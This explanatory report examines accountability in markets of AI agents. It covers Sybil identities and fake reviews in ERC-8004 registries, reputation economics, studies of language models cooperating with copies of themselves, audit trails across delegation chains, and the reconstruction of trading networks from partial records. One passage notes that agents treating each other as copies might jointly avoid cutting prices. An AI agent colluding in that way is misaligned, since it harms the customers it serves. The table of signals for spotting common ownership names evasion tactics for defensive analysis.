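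Wiz described the ratio as a likely sign of a young field rather than a flaw. A company may reasonably use a separate agent for each customer or task, so running many agents is not fraud in itself. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found several harmless cases in ERC-8004, a set of public blockchain registries where anyone can register or rate an agent. They examined about 173,000 registrations made on three blockchains up to May 2026. On Ethereum, 1% of wallets held 58.5% of the agents. But some large holders were platforms that registered agents for other people. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities on the Base blockchain and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses.

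An even spread of agents across wallets is also weak evidence of separate owners, because one owner can open a wallet for each agent. Doing so is deceptive when the owner presents the agents as independent to someone who relies on their independence.

### When a bad reputation restrains an agent

An owner can also use identities one after another, dropping each once it has a bad record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a community whose members meet in random pairs each round. Each member of a pair gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can look up the record of every name.

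When names are permanent, a mild rule is enough to keep people honest. Members refuse to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round. The rule fails when people can change names freely, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and newcomers are treated well. The community can make people honest again by treating newcomers badly for a while, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues, so that a new name is worth less than an old one with a clean record.

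Honest newcomers pay the dues too. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better. If a fraction α of members leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the average payoff per round falls from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α)

The loss is about 5% when a tenth of the members leave each round and about 14% when a quarter do. The proof covers turnover below 30%. Many agents exist only for one task, so a market whose members distrust every new agent could lose more than a community of people would.

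An invented example shows how much permanence matters. A selling agent earns its owner 10 a period, and the owner values profit one period away at 95% of profit now (a discount factor of 0.95). If the market can ban the owner for good, a ban costs

10 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 10 × 0.95/0.05 = 190

If the owner can instead buy a new identity for 1 and return to full profit after five lost periods, getting caught costs

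1 + 10 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁵) ≈ 44

A fraud worth 100 is profitable for an owner who can start again, but not for one who faces a permanent ban. Restarting may cost even less than 44, because the calculation assumes that the owner stays honest afterwards. To deter the fraud, the market could make newcomers wait 15 periods for full profit instead of five, or charge a little over 57 for an identity instead of 1, but either measure would hurt honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick add that a fee high enough to deter rich participants may keep poor ones out.

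The fraud in this example is always worth 100, but in practice a trusted agent handles more money and could steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this. An agent with better ratings and a longer record attracts more business, earns a fee on it, and can at any point take a share of the money it is handling and start again. A good reputation therefore increases both the amount the agent could steal and the future fees it would lose by stealing.

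Their simulations use a fee of 6% and assume that a dishonest agent could take 70% of the money it handles. If reputations change slowly, the fees from staying honest are worth 0.06/(1 − β) times the money handled each period, where β is the discount factor. At β = 0.95 this comes to 1.2, well above the 0.7 an agent could steal, and the advantage of staying honest grows as the agent handles more money. At β = 0.9 it comes to only 0.6, so stealing pays more, and increasingly so as the agent handles more money. An operator that automatically raises spending limits for highly rated agents could therefore make fraud more attractive to owners who don't expect to stay long.

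Gatta and colleagues also found that having to start again from nothing after being caught deterred an established agent more than keeping its old identity with a bad mark. The marked agent kept its long record and some of the business that came with it. Permanently banning the owner would deter more than either, but is only possible if the owner can be identified.

Market operators who can't tell which agents share an owner or a model can require a deposit and keep it after a fraud. In the market model, larger deposits generally reduced the range of reputations at which cheating was profitable. They also tied up money that honest agents could have used elsewhere, and honest agents put less effort into quality as the deposit rose.

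Owners can also sell an agent's good reputation. An ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token, so a buyer could acquire the agent's record without having earned it.

### Signs of common control

An operator that cannot verify owners has to look for traces of them.

| Signal | What suggests one owner | Innocent explanation | How an owner can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment accounts | Agents use one account, or one account supplied their first money | A shared employer, exchange or payment company | Open separate accounts |
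| Keys | One key signs for several agents | An operator signs for all its customers | Generate a key for each agent |
| Hosting | Agents share network addresses or a cloud account | Unrelated firms use the same cloud company | Spread agents across several hosts |
| Timing | Agents register, act and go quiet together | The same software runs on the same schedule | Add random delays |
| Mutual endorsements | Agents praise each other or the same outsiders | They are regular trading partners | Pass the praise around a larger ring |

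Some of these signals are harder to fake than others. A new key is free, while a new bank account usually requires another set of identity documents, so payment evidence is probably the best an operator can get. Payment evidence is weaker on a blockchain, where anyone can open a wallet without showing documents.

ERC-8004's Reputation Registry stops an owner from rating her own agent, but it checks only the address, so she can rate the agent from a second wallet. Xiong and colleagues looked for fake reviewers by tracing who first sent money to each reviewer's wallet and grouping reviewers whose funding led back to one source. The test flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged group was only about 45 of 76 reviewers, but it supplied 96% of the ratings. On Base, removing the flagged reviewers left 86.8% of rated agents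 with no ratings.

Faking a rating also cost very little, with a median of $0.0027 on Base, and one top rating was enough to raise the median agent's average to 90 out of 100. Some reviewers rated the same agent repeatedly, in one case 1,181 times. The largest groups of reviewers moved from agent to agent, leaving the same scores and labels.

This is strong evidence of automated reviewing, but weaker evidence of common ownership, because customers of one exchange may all receive their first coins from the exchange's wallet. Xiong and colleagues excluded automated contracts as funders for a related reason, but an exchange can also pay from an ordinary account. Among agents on BNB Smart Chain that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings lowered the median score by about 9 points. Some owners may have been attacking rivals, or a rating service may have scored everyone by formula. There was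 no list of true owners to compare the flags with, so the test's error rate is unknown.

### False alarms

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms if few pairs of agents share an owner. Suppose that 1% of pairs do, and that a test flags 90% of those pairs and 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 pairs, 100 share an owner, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 198 of the other 9,900, so only about 31% of the 288 flagged pairs share an owner. A market of 1,000 agents has 499,500 possible pairs, and the test would wrongly flag about 9,900 of them.

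Even if a test found all 100 true pairs, only 34% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise that figure to 82%. Running a second test with the original error rates on the flagged pairs would raise it to 95%, but only if the second test's mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. That is hard to achieve, because two small shops that buy the same off-the-shelf selling agent may share a host, a payment company and an update schedule, and so look like one owner on several tests.

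Grouping agents by owner makes matching errors spread. If a system matches agent A with B and B with C, it will also treat A and C as having the same owner. A single false match can therefore put the agents of two unrelated companies in one group.

A flag that is wrong two times out of three is a poor basis for a ban, but it may justify asking for ownership documents or counting a suspicious group as one reviewer until it provides them. Xiong and colleagues recommend capping how much any one funder or group of linked reviewers can contribute to a score. An honest reviewer flagged by mistake then loses some influence but keeps their account.

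*AgentValve* (2026) applies a similar idea to money and does not need to identify the fakes. Honest agents limit how much they will risk with the agents they trust. Fake identities can declare unlimited trust in one another, but this does not increase the amount honest agents will risk on the group. If that amount is €600 in total, a fraudulent ring can put at most €600 at risk, however many identities it has. The ring could still put more at risk by behaving well until the honest agents raised their limits.

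### Tying agents to verified owners

The more direct approach is to establish who owns an agent before admitting it. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls trusted certification the most commonly cited defence and the only one that could eliminate Sybil attacks. It also notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each party gets only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive, and the certifying authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

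A marketplace can spend less on verifying owners by relying on checks that a bank or company register has already made. But a company can set up ten subsidiaries, each with genuine documents, and an individual can pay a friend to register for her. The marketplace therefore needs to know who controls each registered owner, which is harder to check than a name.

Proof of personhood aims to show that someone is a unique human, using biometrics or social connections, and can do so without revealing their name. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that this doesn't work for AI agents, which have no body to scan and cost almost nothing to copy. It suggests that uniqueness could instead rest on a fingerprint of the agent's model, a statement from its operator or a deposit. The fingerprint looks like the weakest of these for finding owners, since unrelated owners can use the same model and one owner can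 use several.

Proof of personhood could still help if the market required each agent to carry a credential from the person who owns it and capped the number of agents per person. People could get around the cap by renting other people's allowances, and anyone unable or unwilling to give a biometric would be shut out. Companies would need a separate system.

Friedman and Resnick proposed an early version, which they called once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and issues one identifier per person for each community. It signs the identifier without seeing it, using a technique called a blind signature. Other members can recognise the holder for as long as she stays, but neither they nor the intermediary can connect the identifier to her name.

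The intermediary still has to make sure that two applicants are different people, so the scheme needs the central authority that Douceur considered unavoidable. If the holder commits fraud, a court cannot find out from the intermediary who she is, but the market can exclude her identifier, which she cannot replace. The punishment doesn't have to be permanent, though. In Friedman and Resnick's model, one round of bad treatment was enough punishment.

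### Different owners, same model

Even a complete register of owners would not show which agents run on the same model. If 200 unrelated travellers use agents that share a model, those agents may all misread the same cancellation clause or pick the same hotel. A test based on timing or wording may then wrongly flag them as having one owner.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models play short games against copies of themselves. They told each player that the others ran the same model, and gave the players no way to communicate. They scored outcomes from −1, the worst joint result, to 1, the best, with 0 as the standard prediction for players who choose independently.

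The two strongest models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 in nearly every game. Smaller models often did well when both players gained by making the same choice, but several scored below −0.5 in games that rewarded different choices, because the copies kept making the same choice. Most of the smaller models also scored below 0 in games with four to six players and three options each. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of those games because of the cost.

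The low scores are relevant to markets where agents need to spread out, such as buyers choosing among suppliers with limited stock. The study compared players who had been told they were facing copies with a theoretical prediction, not with copies who had not been told, so it cannot show how much the players used that information. They may have matched only because the same model tends to give the same answer.

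Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, varied what nine models were told about their similarity to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, which has the same structure as Friedman and Resnick's, a player does better by cheating whatever the other player does. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, cheated almost every time. The researchers then told the models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always cheated at 0% and always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 60% and 80%.

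Some models treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and they usually assumed that the other player would otherwise cheat. With Friedman and Resnick's payoffs and a score of s, cooperating then brings 1 with probability s and −1 with probability 1 − s, or 2s − 1 on average. Cheating brings 0, so cooperating is better once s passes 50%.

Other models behaved differently. GPT 5.4 mini cheated even at a score of 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. Kundu and colleagues ran each setting only ten times, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences between models are too large to be due to chance.

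The models were also poor judges of similarity. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. When models read another model's answers and reasoning and judged how similar they were to their own, they consistently rated them as very similar. In an earlier experiment, *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models changed how much they contributed to a shared pot when told that they were playing against themselves, which was false for some of them. An agent's opinion that it is facing a copy of itself is therefore weak evidence. A counterparty might also gain by claiming to be a copy, although in these experiments the researchers supplied the information.

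More cooperation between agents can harm people outside the deal. For example, two selling agents that treat each other as copies might both avoid cutting prices, so their customers would pay more.

The simplest way to find shared models is to ask each deployer which model it uses and, ideally, have the provider confirm the answer. An operator could also put the same difficult questions to two agents and compare their mistakes. But different models often agree on wrong answers, as in the test Reid and colleagues cite, so only agreement well above the usual level would suggest a shared model. A deployer's instructions could also change an agent's answers enough to hide a shared model.

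## Tracing a deal through a chain of agents

People may know who owns every agent in a market and still be unable to tell which agent made a particular purchase go wrong. Attribution, which means finding out which agents and principals caused an outcome, gets harder when an instruction passes through several companies before anyone carries it out.

Suppose a customer asks her assistant to buy a fridge that is no wider than 60 cm, costs at most €700 and can be delivered on Saturday. The assistant gives the job to a shopping agent that another company runs. The shopping agent orders from a shop's selling agent, which books a courier's delivery agent, which sends the job to a driver's phone. On Saturday the driver brings a fridge that is 70 cm wide. The assistant may have left out the width, or the shopping agent may have picked the wrong model. The selling agent may have substituted another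 fridge when the first sold out, or the courier may have collected the wrong box.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a user asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Three companies' agents handled the booking, and the user doesn't know which company to ask for a refund.

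The fridge purchase contains two delegation chains with a deal between them. The customer's authority runs through the assistant to the shopping agent. The selling agent and the delivery agent act for the shop. An investigator who treated the whole path as one delegation would look for the customer's approval of decisions that belonged to the shop, such as which courier to use.

### What each company's log holds

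Each company has a log, and the four logs might look like this:

| Company | Contents | Reference | Clock | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The customer's request, the task sent on | Conversation number | Universal time | 30 days |
| Shopping agent | The task received, offers compared, the order sent | Job number | Universal time, 3 minutes fast | 90 days |
| Shop | The order, payment, stock, any substitution | Order number | Local time | 6 years |
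| Courier | Parcel size, pickup and delivery scans | Tracking number | Local time on drivers' phones | 60 days |

Each company assigns its own reference numbers and has little reason to store anyone else's. Some adjacent companies in the chain can still match their records. For example, the shop will probably keep the courier's tracking number. Records are more likely to be unmatchable between the assistant and the shopping agent, especially if the shopping company places all its customers' orders through one account. An investigator could try matching by price and time instead, but if the shopping company bought 12 of the same fridge at the same price that hour, there would be 12 candidates and no way to choose between them.

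The shopping company's clock is also three minutes fast, so its order appears to reach the shop before it was sent. The records use different formats too. The assistant has the width in a sentence, as "60 cm", while the shop has 600 in a field for millimetres. If the customer complains after five weeks, the only record of what she asked for will be gone, although the shop will have her invoice for years.

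Better logging inside each company would fix little of this. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) argues that system logs, tracing tools and authorisation systems each capture one aspect of what happened, and that there is no common way to connect the user's intent, delegations, permissions and resulting actions across organisations.

### A record that others can join

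Six fields would be enough to connect the steps. For the shopping agent's order, they might read as follows:

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Fridge, at most 60 cm wide, for Saturday | Whether the agent did what it was asked |
| Delegated authority | Spend up to €700 by Friday | Whether it was allowed to |
| Acting instance | Copy 31 of the shopping agent, with its key | Which prompt and model version were involved |
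| Counterparty | The shop's selling agent | Whose records to ask for next |
| Time | 14:02, universal time | Which limits applied at that moment |
| Previous step | The number of the assistant's record | How the order connects to the customer |

The instruction and the authority need separate fields because an agent can violate one without violating the other. If the customer had asked for a fridge under €500 but left the spending limit at €700, buying a €650 fridge would go against her instruction without exceeding the agent's authority. The instruction field should also hold the words the agent received, since agents often rephrase a task before passing it on and can drop a requirement.

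It helps if each record of a purchase carries two numbers, one shared by all the purchase's records and one that identifies the record of the previous step. An investigator can use the shared number to collect the records and the other to put them in order, even when the systems' clocks disagree. If a record in the middle is missing, the investigator can tell because the next record identifies one that nobody can produce. A missing last record can't be detected this way because no other record identifies it.

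With these records, the investigator can check the width at each step. If it is 60 cm in both the assistant's task and the shopping agent's order, but the shop's dispatch record lists a wider model, the substitution is the likely cause. But the selling agent may have proposed the wider model and the shopping agent accepted it, so the investigator also needs the messages between them.

### What signatures and tamper-evident logs prove

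If the shop signs its dispatch record, anyone can check that the holder of the shop's key signed exactly that text. The shop can still delete the record. It can also sign a different one later and backdate it, because the date is only part of the text it signs.

A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, which comes out completely different if even one character changes. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

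hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If the shop alters entry 40, the hash of that entry changes, and so does every hash after it. A customer or auditor who kept the hash of entry 100 will find that it no longer matches the log. But if nobody outside the shop kept a hash, the shop can recalculate every hash from entry 40 onwards and present a consistent log, which is then no use as evidence against the shop.

None of this helps if the entry was false when the shop wrote it. The selling agent could record a 60 cm fridge while the warehouse loads a 70 cm one, and the signature and hashes would still be valid. The courier's measurement of the box would expose the error, because the courier made it separately and has less reason to misreport it. Some facts have no independent record to check against, such as whether the first model had really sold out.

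Some designs have both parties record each deal. A listing of IETF drafts, *ids by month 202606* (2026), includes an extension to one such design, TrustChain, which builds the record of each deal from a pair of half-blocks. For actions without a counterparty, an agent keeps its own signed, hash-chained log. Two parties who collude can still sign matching false records.

### The IETF draft

In the architecture that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose, the user's system, the agent and the outside service each record their own part of an interaction, so no central observer has to see everything. The draft defines four types of record:

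- Interaction records hold prompts, replies, approvals and refusals, including conversations between agents.
- Action records describe what happened at the point where an action took effect, such as the shop's system accepting an order.
- Delegation records show who passed what authority to whom, and with what limits.
- Authorisation transition records hold changes in permission, such as a new approval or a revocation.

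If the customer had cut her limit from €700 to €600 while the agents were working, an investigator could replay the authorisation changes in order and find which limit applied when the shopping agent placed its order.

Each request carries an "audit context" that connects the records. It contains a number for the whole job, the number of the preceding event, the current actor, the party it acts for, the chain of actors so far and a reference to the current permissions. A company could send this in the headers of a web request or inside the access token the agent presents. Nobody may remove or reorder earlier actors in the chain.

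By joining records into one trail, an auditor could find mismatches that no single record reveals, as the draft's sample records illustrate. At 10:00 an agent creates a calendar entry, using a permission to write to the calendar. At 10:01 it gives a sub-agent permission to send email. At 10:02 the user approves extending the agent's permission from reading the calendar to writing to it. All three records carry the same job number. Taken literally, they show that the agent wrote to the calendar two minutes before it was allowed to, and that it passed on an email permission not listed among its own. However, these records are illustrations with placeholder names, and a real trail might contain another grant that explains both mismatches.

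The draft treats an agent as a kind of "workload", a running program with an identifier inside one organisation's domain. The program generates its own key and receives a short-lived credential tied to that key. A further label would distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary program and from a client that a person operates.

Authority is harder to check when it comes from another company. The IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), another draft, explains that the two organisations usually have no agreement covering the interaction. The rule that each delegation may only narrow the authority often depends on the issuing company's own policy, and an outsider can't tell from the credential whether the company followed it.

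**Attestation** is evidence of which software was running, and in what configuration, when a record was produced. In its stronger form, a separate verifier examines the evidence and issues a result. In its weakest form, the company just signs a claim about itself. Attestation could show that the shopping company's recording software was the approved version, but not that the model had correctly interpreted "no wider than 60 cm". If there is no evidence, the record can include a note that it is missing.

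**Transparency receipts.** A company submits a signed record, or only its hash, to a log whose existing entries can't be changed, and the log returns a receipt. The company can't later deny that the record existed in that form when it was registered. Kühlewind and Birkholz want companies to register consequential records before the records leave the operating environment, or as soon as the network allows. This leaves a company less time to rewrite a record after learning of a complaint. A company can still register a false record straight away and get a valid receipt for it.

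The draft requires the auditing service to be logically distinct from the agent it records, because an agent's own records cannot settle a dispute with a third party. It also allows a cheaper arrangement, in which each agent has its own record store and sends copies of its records to the other agent's store. This requires more trust in the two companies, though the shop would at least have a copy of what the shopping agent recorded.

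Kühlewind and Birkholz list three problems their design does not solve: a service that refuses to record what happened, collusion among everyone involved, and a model whose aims are wrong. The design is meant for investigations after the event, not for stopping a bad deal in progress.

In May, an engineer raised a more ordinary difficulty on an IETF mailing list, asking for guidance on how to preserve a chain when one of its steps uses cookies, API keys or a site's own session tokens (Sweeney, 2026). Many consumer agents work this way. Perplexity's Comet assistant, for instance, shops on Amazon through the customer's logged-in browser, and an ordinary login has no place for an audit context.

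### Where the IETF work stands

The current draft is dated 7 September 2026 and expires on 11 March 2027 unless Kühlewind and Birkholz renew it. It is an individual submission, so it has no formal standing as a standard. It leaves the record formats and web headers to later specifications, so two companies could both follow it today and produce incompatible records. The transparency-log architecture it relies on is also a draft, cited at version 22.

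In May, Kühlewind asked the IETF to hold a "Birds of a Feather" session, its format for initial discussions of a topic. The session, called AUDIT, was meant to lead to a working group that would write those specifications. The IETF declined the request on 6 July without giving a reason, according to the request's history. A session with the same name did meet at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November, Flanagan reports. The IETF agenda set aside 90 minutes, a third of it for open discussion of the group's scope and charter, and ruled out presentations of draft solutions. It is not clear whether a working group will follow.

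Market operators who want traceable deals in the meantime will have to require the fields in their own rules. This is easiest when all the agents use one platform. In the fridge purchase, the platform's rules might bind the shopping agent and the shop but not the assistant or the courier.

### How gaps compound

The fridge purchase has five crossings: customer to assistant, assistant to shopping agent, shopping agent to selling agent, selling agent to delivery agent, and delivery agent to driver. If each leaves a joinable record 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, the chance of a complete chain is

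0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

With ten crossings, 35% of chains would be complete. For 90% of chains to be complete with five crossings, each crossing would need to succeed about 98% of the time.

Failures are unlikely to be independent. If the same faulty update makes all five records fail together, 90% of chains survive, but only 50% do if the failures always fall on different purchases. The average success rate per crossing is therefore a fairly poor guide to how many whole chains an investigator can rebuild. Disputed purchases may be harder to trace than average, because they more often involve something unusual, such as a substitution, and because a company at fault has a motive to lose the record.

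A deal is much more likely to be traceable through the whole chain if both sides record each crossing. If each side independently keeps its record 90% of the time, both lose it only 1% of the time, and the full chain can be traced 95% of the time. This works only if either record is enough on its own to link the two sides, so both must include the shared number.

Finding the weakest crossing also helps. If four crossings succeed 95% of the time and the fifth only 70%, 57% of chains are complete. Raising the fifth to 95% would bring the total to 77%, while making one of the others perfect would bring it only to 60%.

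### Warning signs, and a test

An operator can watch for signs that a trace is failing before anyone needs it:

- Records point to a previous step that nobody can produce.
- A step carries an earlier time than the step that caused it.
- One party to a deal has a record of it and the other has none.
- The list of earlier actors gets shorter as the job moves along.
- Many records name a shared service account where an instance should be.
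- Receipts are dated hours or days after the events they cover.
- The number of records falls while the number of deals holds steady.

Records can be clean and still be impossible to join. The operator can test for this directly by placing orders whose true path it knows. It places, say, 200 orders through ordinary accounts and keeps a private list of every agent involved. Later, it gives an investigator only what a complaint would contain, such as a tracking number and a description of the problem. The investigator tries to rebuild each chain from the companies' records, and the operator compares the results with its list.

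The operator should count wrong chains separately from incomplete ones, because an incomplete chain leaves a dispute open, while a wrong one may lead people to blame an uninvolved company. The operator should also record where each chain broke, to identify which handoff between agents is weak.

If the investigator rebuilds 118 of the 200 chains correctly, the success rate is 59%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Even if the investigator fully rebuilds all 30 chains in a smaller test, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%.

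The test orders should include awkward cases, such as a cancelled order, a spending limit that changes halfway, or a job that one agent splits between two sub-agents. For some orders, testers should wait until a typical complaint would arrive before they reconstruct the chain, because a chain that is complete on the first day may have gaps weeks later. The companies should agree to the test in advance without knowing which orders belong to it. Even then, the test mostly detects careless record-keeping, and a company that hides records only when it is at fault could pass.

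### Objections

An operator will probably hear complaints about cost first. Storage is probably a small part of that cost. A market with a million purchases a day and 12 two-kilobyte records per purchase would produce 24 gigabytes a day, or about nine terabytes a year. Changing every company's systems, protecting the keys and answering requests cost more, and the burden is greatest for small sellers. An operator could require full records only above a certain value, but a fraud spread across many small purchases would then leave less complete records.

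An audit context that travels with a job can also expose company secrets. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that it reveals roughly how large the job is, how it is organised and who handled it earlier. The shop could learn which assistants send business to the shopping company and try to deal with them directly. They propose replacing the list of earlier actors with a meaningless number when the job leaves the company. The company keeps its own record of what the number stands for and shows it to an auditor after an incident.

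Personal data is the hardest of the three, because a useful record of an instruction contains what the customer said. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering only a hash of a conversation and keeping its contents elsewhere, or encrypting sensitive parts so that only a particular auditor can read them. A hash alone can reveal a price, because there are only 70,000 possible prices up to €700 and a laptop can hash them all in moments to find the match. Adding a long random number to the price before hashing prevents this, provided the number stays secret. The receipt would still reveal that some interaction took place at a certain time.

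Companies can also disclose only part of a record. The assistant's company hashes each field separately, using a different random number for each, and signs the list of hashes. In the fridge dispute, it could then reveal the width and keep the budget and delivery address private. The investigator would check the revealed width against the signed list.

Flanagan's concern about services linking a person's activities also applies to the shared job number. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose giving each service a different number where the services don't need to match records themselves. Someone then has to keep the table that connects the numbers. If that table is lost or deleted on schedule, the deal can no longer be traced through the whole chain, just as if a record were missing.

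Holding records locally has the same weakness, and it also relies on the company at fault to open its own files. Registered hashes reduce the second problem. If the shop registered a hash of its dispatch record but refuses to produce the record, the investigator can show that it existed, and the refusal can count as evidence against the shop under the market's rules. This helps much less if the shop never registered a hash.

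## Estimating the network of dealings from partial records

A supervisor may know how much each participant in a market bought and sold without knowing who dealt with whom. For example, a payment company might share each account's monthly total but keep the individual deals confidential. Totals limit the possible networks, but many different networks can fit them.

### What totals leave open

Suppose buyer A spends 60 and buyer B spends 40, in thousands of euros, while seller X receives 70 and seller Y receives 30. If A bought x from X, the other three amounts follow:

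| | Seller X | Seller Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer A | x | 60 − x | 60 |
| Buyer B | 70 − x | x − 30 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

No purchase can be negative, so x lies between 30, where B buys only from X, and 60, where A buys only from X. The totals prove that A and X dealt with each other, because X received 70 and B had only 40 to spend.

The usual way to pick one answer is maximum entropy, which spreads the money as evenly as the totals allow. If p is the share of all spending that passes between a particular buyer and seller, the method looks for the shares that give the largest value of

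H = −Σ p ln p

H reaches its maximum of 1.28 when x is 42, compared with 1.09 when x is 30 and 0.90 when x is 60. Assuming that A divides its spending as the whole market does gives the same x, because X receives 70% of all the money and 70% of A's 60 is 42.

This is a reasonable guess if the supervisor knows nothing else, but it assumes that no buyer favours any seller. If A and X secretly have the same owner and A buys everything from X, the true figure is 60, and the method misses the relationship the supervisor wants to find. The 42 is more useful as a benchmark, because if a later record puts A's purchases from X at 58, the supervisor has a reason to ask why.

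One extra report can settle this example. If Y reports that B spent 5 with it, then x must be 35, and the other two amounts are 25 and 35. A report that B never dealt with Y also settles it, because x must then be 30. A vaguer report, such as that A spent at least 50 with X, only narrows x to between 50 and 60.

Larger markets need far more reports. With n buyers and m sellers, the totals leave (n − 1)(m − 1) amounts undetermined, which is one amount in the example, 81 with ten buyers and ten sellers, and 9,751 with 200 buyers and 50 sellers. The totals also prove much less about any one pair. They guarantee that a buyer and a seller dealt with each other only if the buyer's spending and the seller's receipts add up to more than the whole market's total. In a large market, only very large buyers and sellers meet that condition. For a buyer with 2% of the spending and a seller with 5% of the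 receipts, the amount could be anything from nothing to everything the buyer spent.

### What central banks learned about hidden exposures

Banking supervisors have the same problem with loans between banks. Each bank's total lending and borrowing may be available, but the individual loans are confidential. Supervisors want to know which banks lent to which because one bank's failure can bring down the banks that lent to it.

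Maximum entropy misrepresents these networks because it connects almost everyone to everyone else. *Assessing systemic risk due to fire sales spillover through maximum entropy network* (2015) cites Paolo Mistrulli's finding that the method produced a fully connected network of loans between Italian banks, although the real network was very sparse.

Anand, van Lelyveld and colleagues (2017), in *The missing links*, ran a much larger comparison. They had the true networks for 25 financial markets in 13 jurisdictions, which ranged in size from six Canadian banks to a US payment system with more than 5,700 participants. For each market, they applied seven reconstruction methods to the participants' totals alone and compared the results with the real network.

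The best method depended on the goal. In 17 of the 25 markets, a method that uses as few links as possible was best at identifying who dealt with whom. Maximum entropy and a close relative were usually better at recovering the sizes of the exposures. Maximum entropy finds nearly every real link, but only because it draws a link between nearly every pair. Scores can also make methods that draw few links look better than they are. Only 1.1% of the possible links existed in the Italian market, so an estimate with no links would have classified about 98.9% of the pairs correctly.

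Anand and colleagues also ranked banks by how much damage each one's failure could do. The methods that spread exposures evenly reproduced this ranking best, which suggested to them that the sizes of exposures mattered more than the pattern of links. *Reconstruction of financial network for robust estimation of systemic risk* (2011) warns that maximum entropy understates how far a failure would spread. Both findings can be true because a method can rank the banks correctly and still underestimate the total damage. A supervisor could therefore use an even-spread estimate to decide which banks to inspect first, but should be wary of using it to judge how bad a failure would be.

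Some methods generate many possible networks instead of one, and these match the known totals only on average. *Critical density for network reconstruction* (2023) finds that below a certain density of links, a typical generated network no longer matches the totals used to generate it. Real financial networks can be sparse enough for this to happen, and a market in which most pairs of agents never deal with each other could be too. The supervisor should at least check each generated network against the known totals.

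The comparison across 13 jurisdictions also avoided a confidentiality problem that competing agent platforms would face. Each authority ran the same code on its own data and shared only summary results with the others. Platforms could do the same to learn which estimation method works best without showing one another any deals. This arrangement would not reveal links between agents on different platforms, because nobody would combine the platforms' records.

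### How small errors grow

Battiston, Caldarelli and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Complexity in Financial Networks*, show that small errors in a regulator's information about contracts can produce large errors in the estimated chance that the whole system fails. Battiston (2020), in slides on the paper, explains this with three arrangements of three banks. In a star, one bank lends to the other two. In a chain, the first lends to the second and the second to the third. In a ring, the third also lends to the first.

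Suppose that each bank has a 5% chance of failing on its own and a 20% chance if every bank it lent to has failed. These percentages are invented, but the method follows the model. The chance that all three fail is then

star: 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.05%

chain: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.2%

ring: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

If the regulator estimates the 20% as 22%, it overestimates the risk by 10% for the star, 21% for the chain and 33% for the ring. The error grows because the mistake enters the calculation once for each bank that depends on another. Getting the arrangement wrong is far worse, since a regulator that mistakes a ring for a star underestimates the risk by a factor of 16.

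The same arithmetic could apply to selling agents that rely on one another to deliver, although many of their links don't last as long as a loan. A seller's failure may not harm a buyer that has already paid and received the goods. The longer-lasting dependencies, such as a shared model or a subcontractor that everyone uses, don't appear in payment totals.

Hidden links can also change how participants behave. Stiglitz (2017), who co-wrote the 2016 paper, argues in slides of the same name that if nobody can see a bank's links, lenders will treat it like the average of similar-looking banks. The bank can then take on riskier links without paying more to borrow. A selling agent that depends on a single fragile supplier would likewise have little reason to find a second if its customers can't tell it apart from better-prepared competitors.

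### Rebuilding the Flash Crash

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered in a single afternoon. Nearly $1 trillion of market value temporarily disappeared, and some shares sold for $1 while others sold for more than $100,000, according to *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT* (Schiffrin, 2025). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, took months to work out what had happened.

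Regulators had plenty of data but had difficulty joining the records. The first official report, which the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published on 18 May, drew on records of more than 19 billion traded shares. It also used the best prices on offer on each exchange, at each millisecond of the day, for more than 7,800 securities, as Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reports. Thomases's *A Step in the Right Direction* describes how dozens of regulators spent four months combining separate audit trails that did not match and were sometimes inaccurate.

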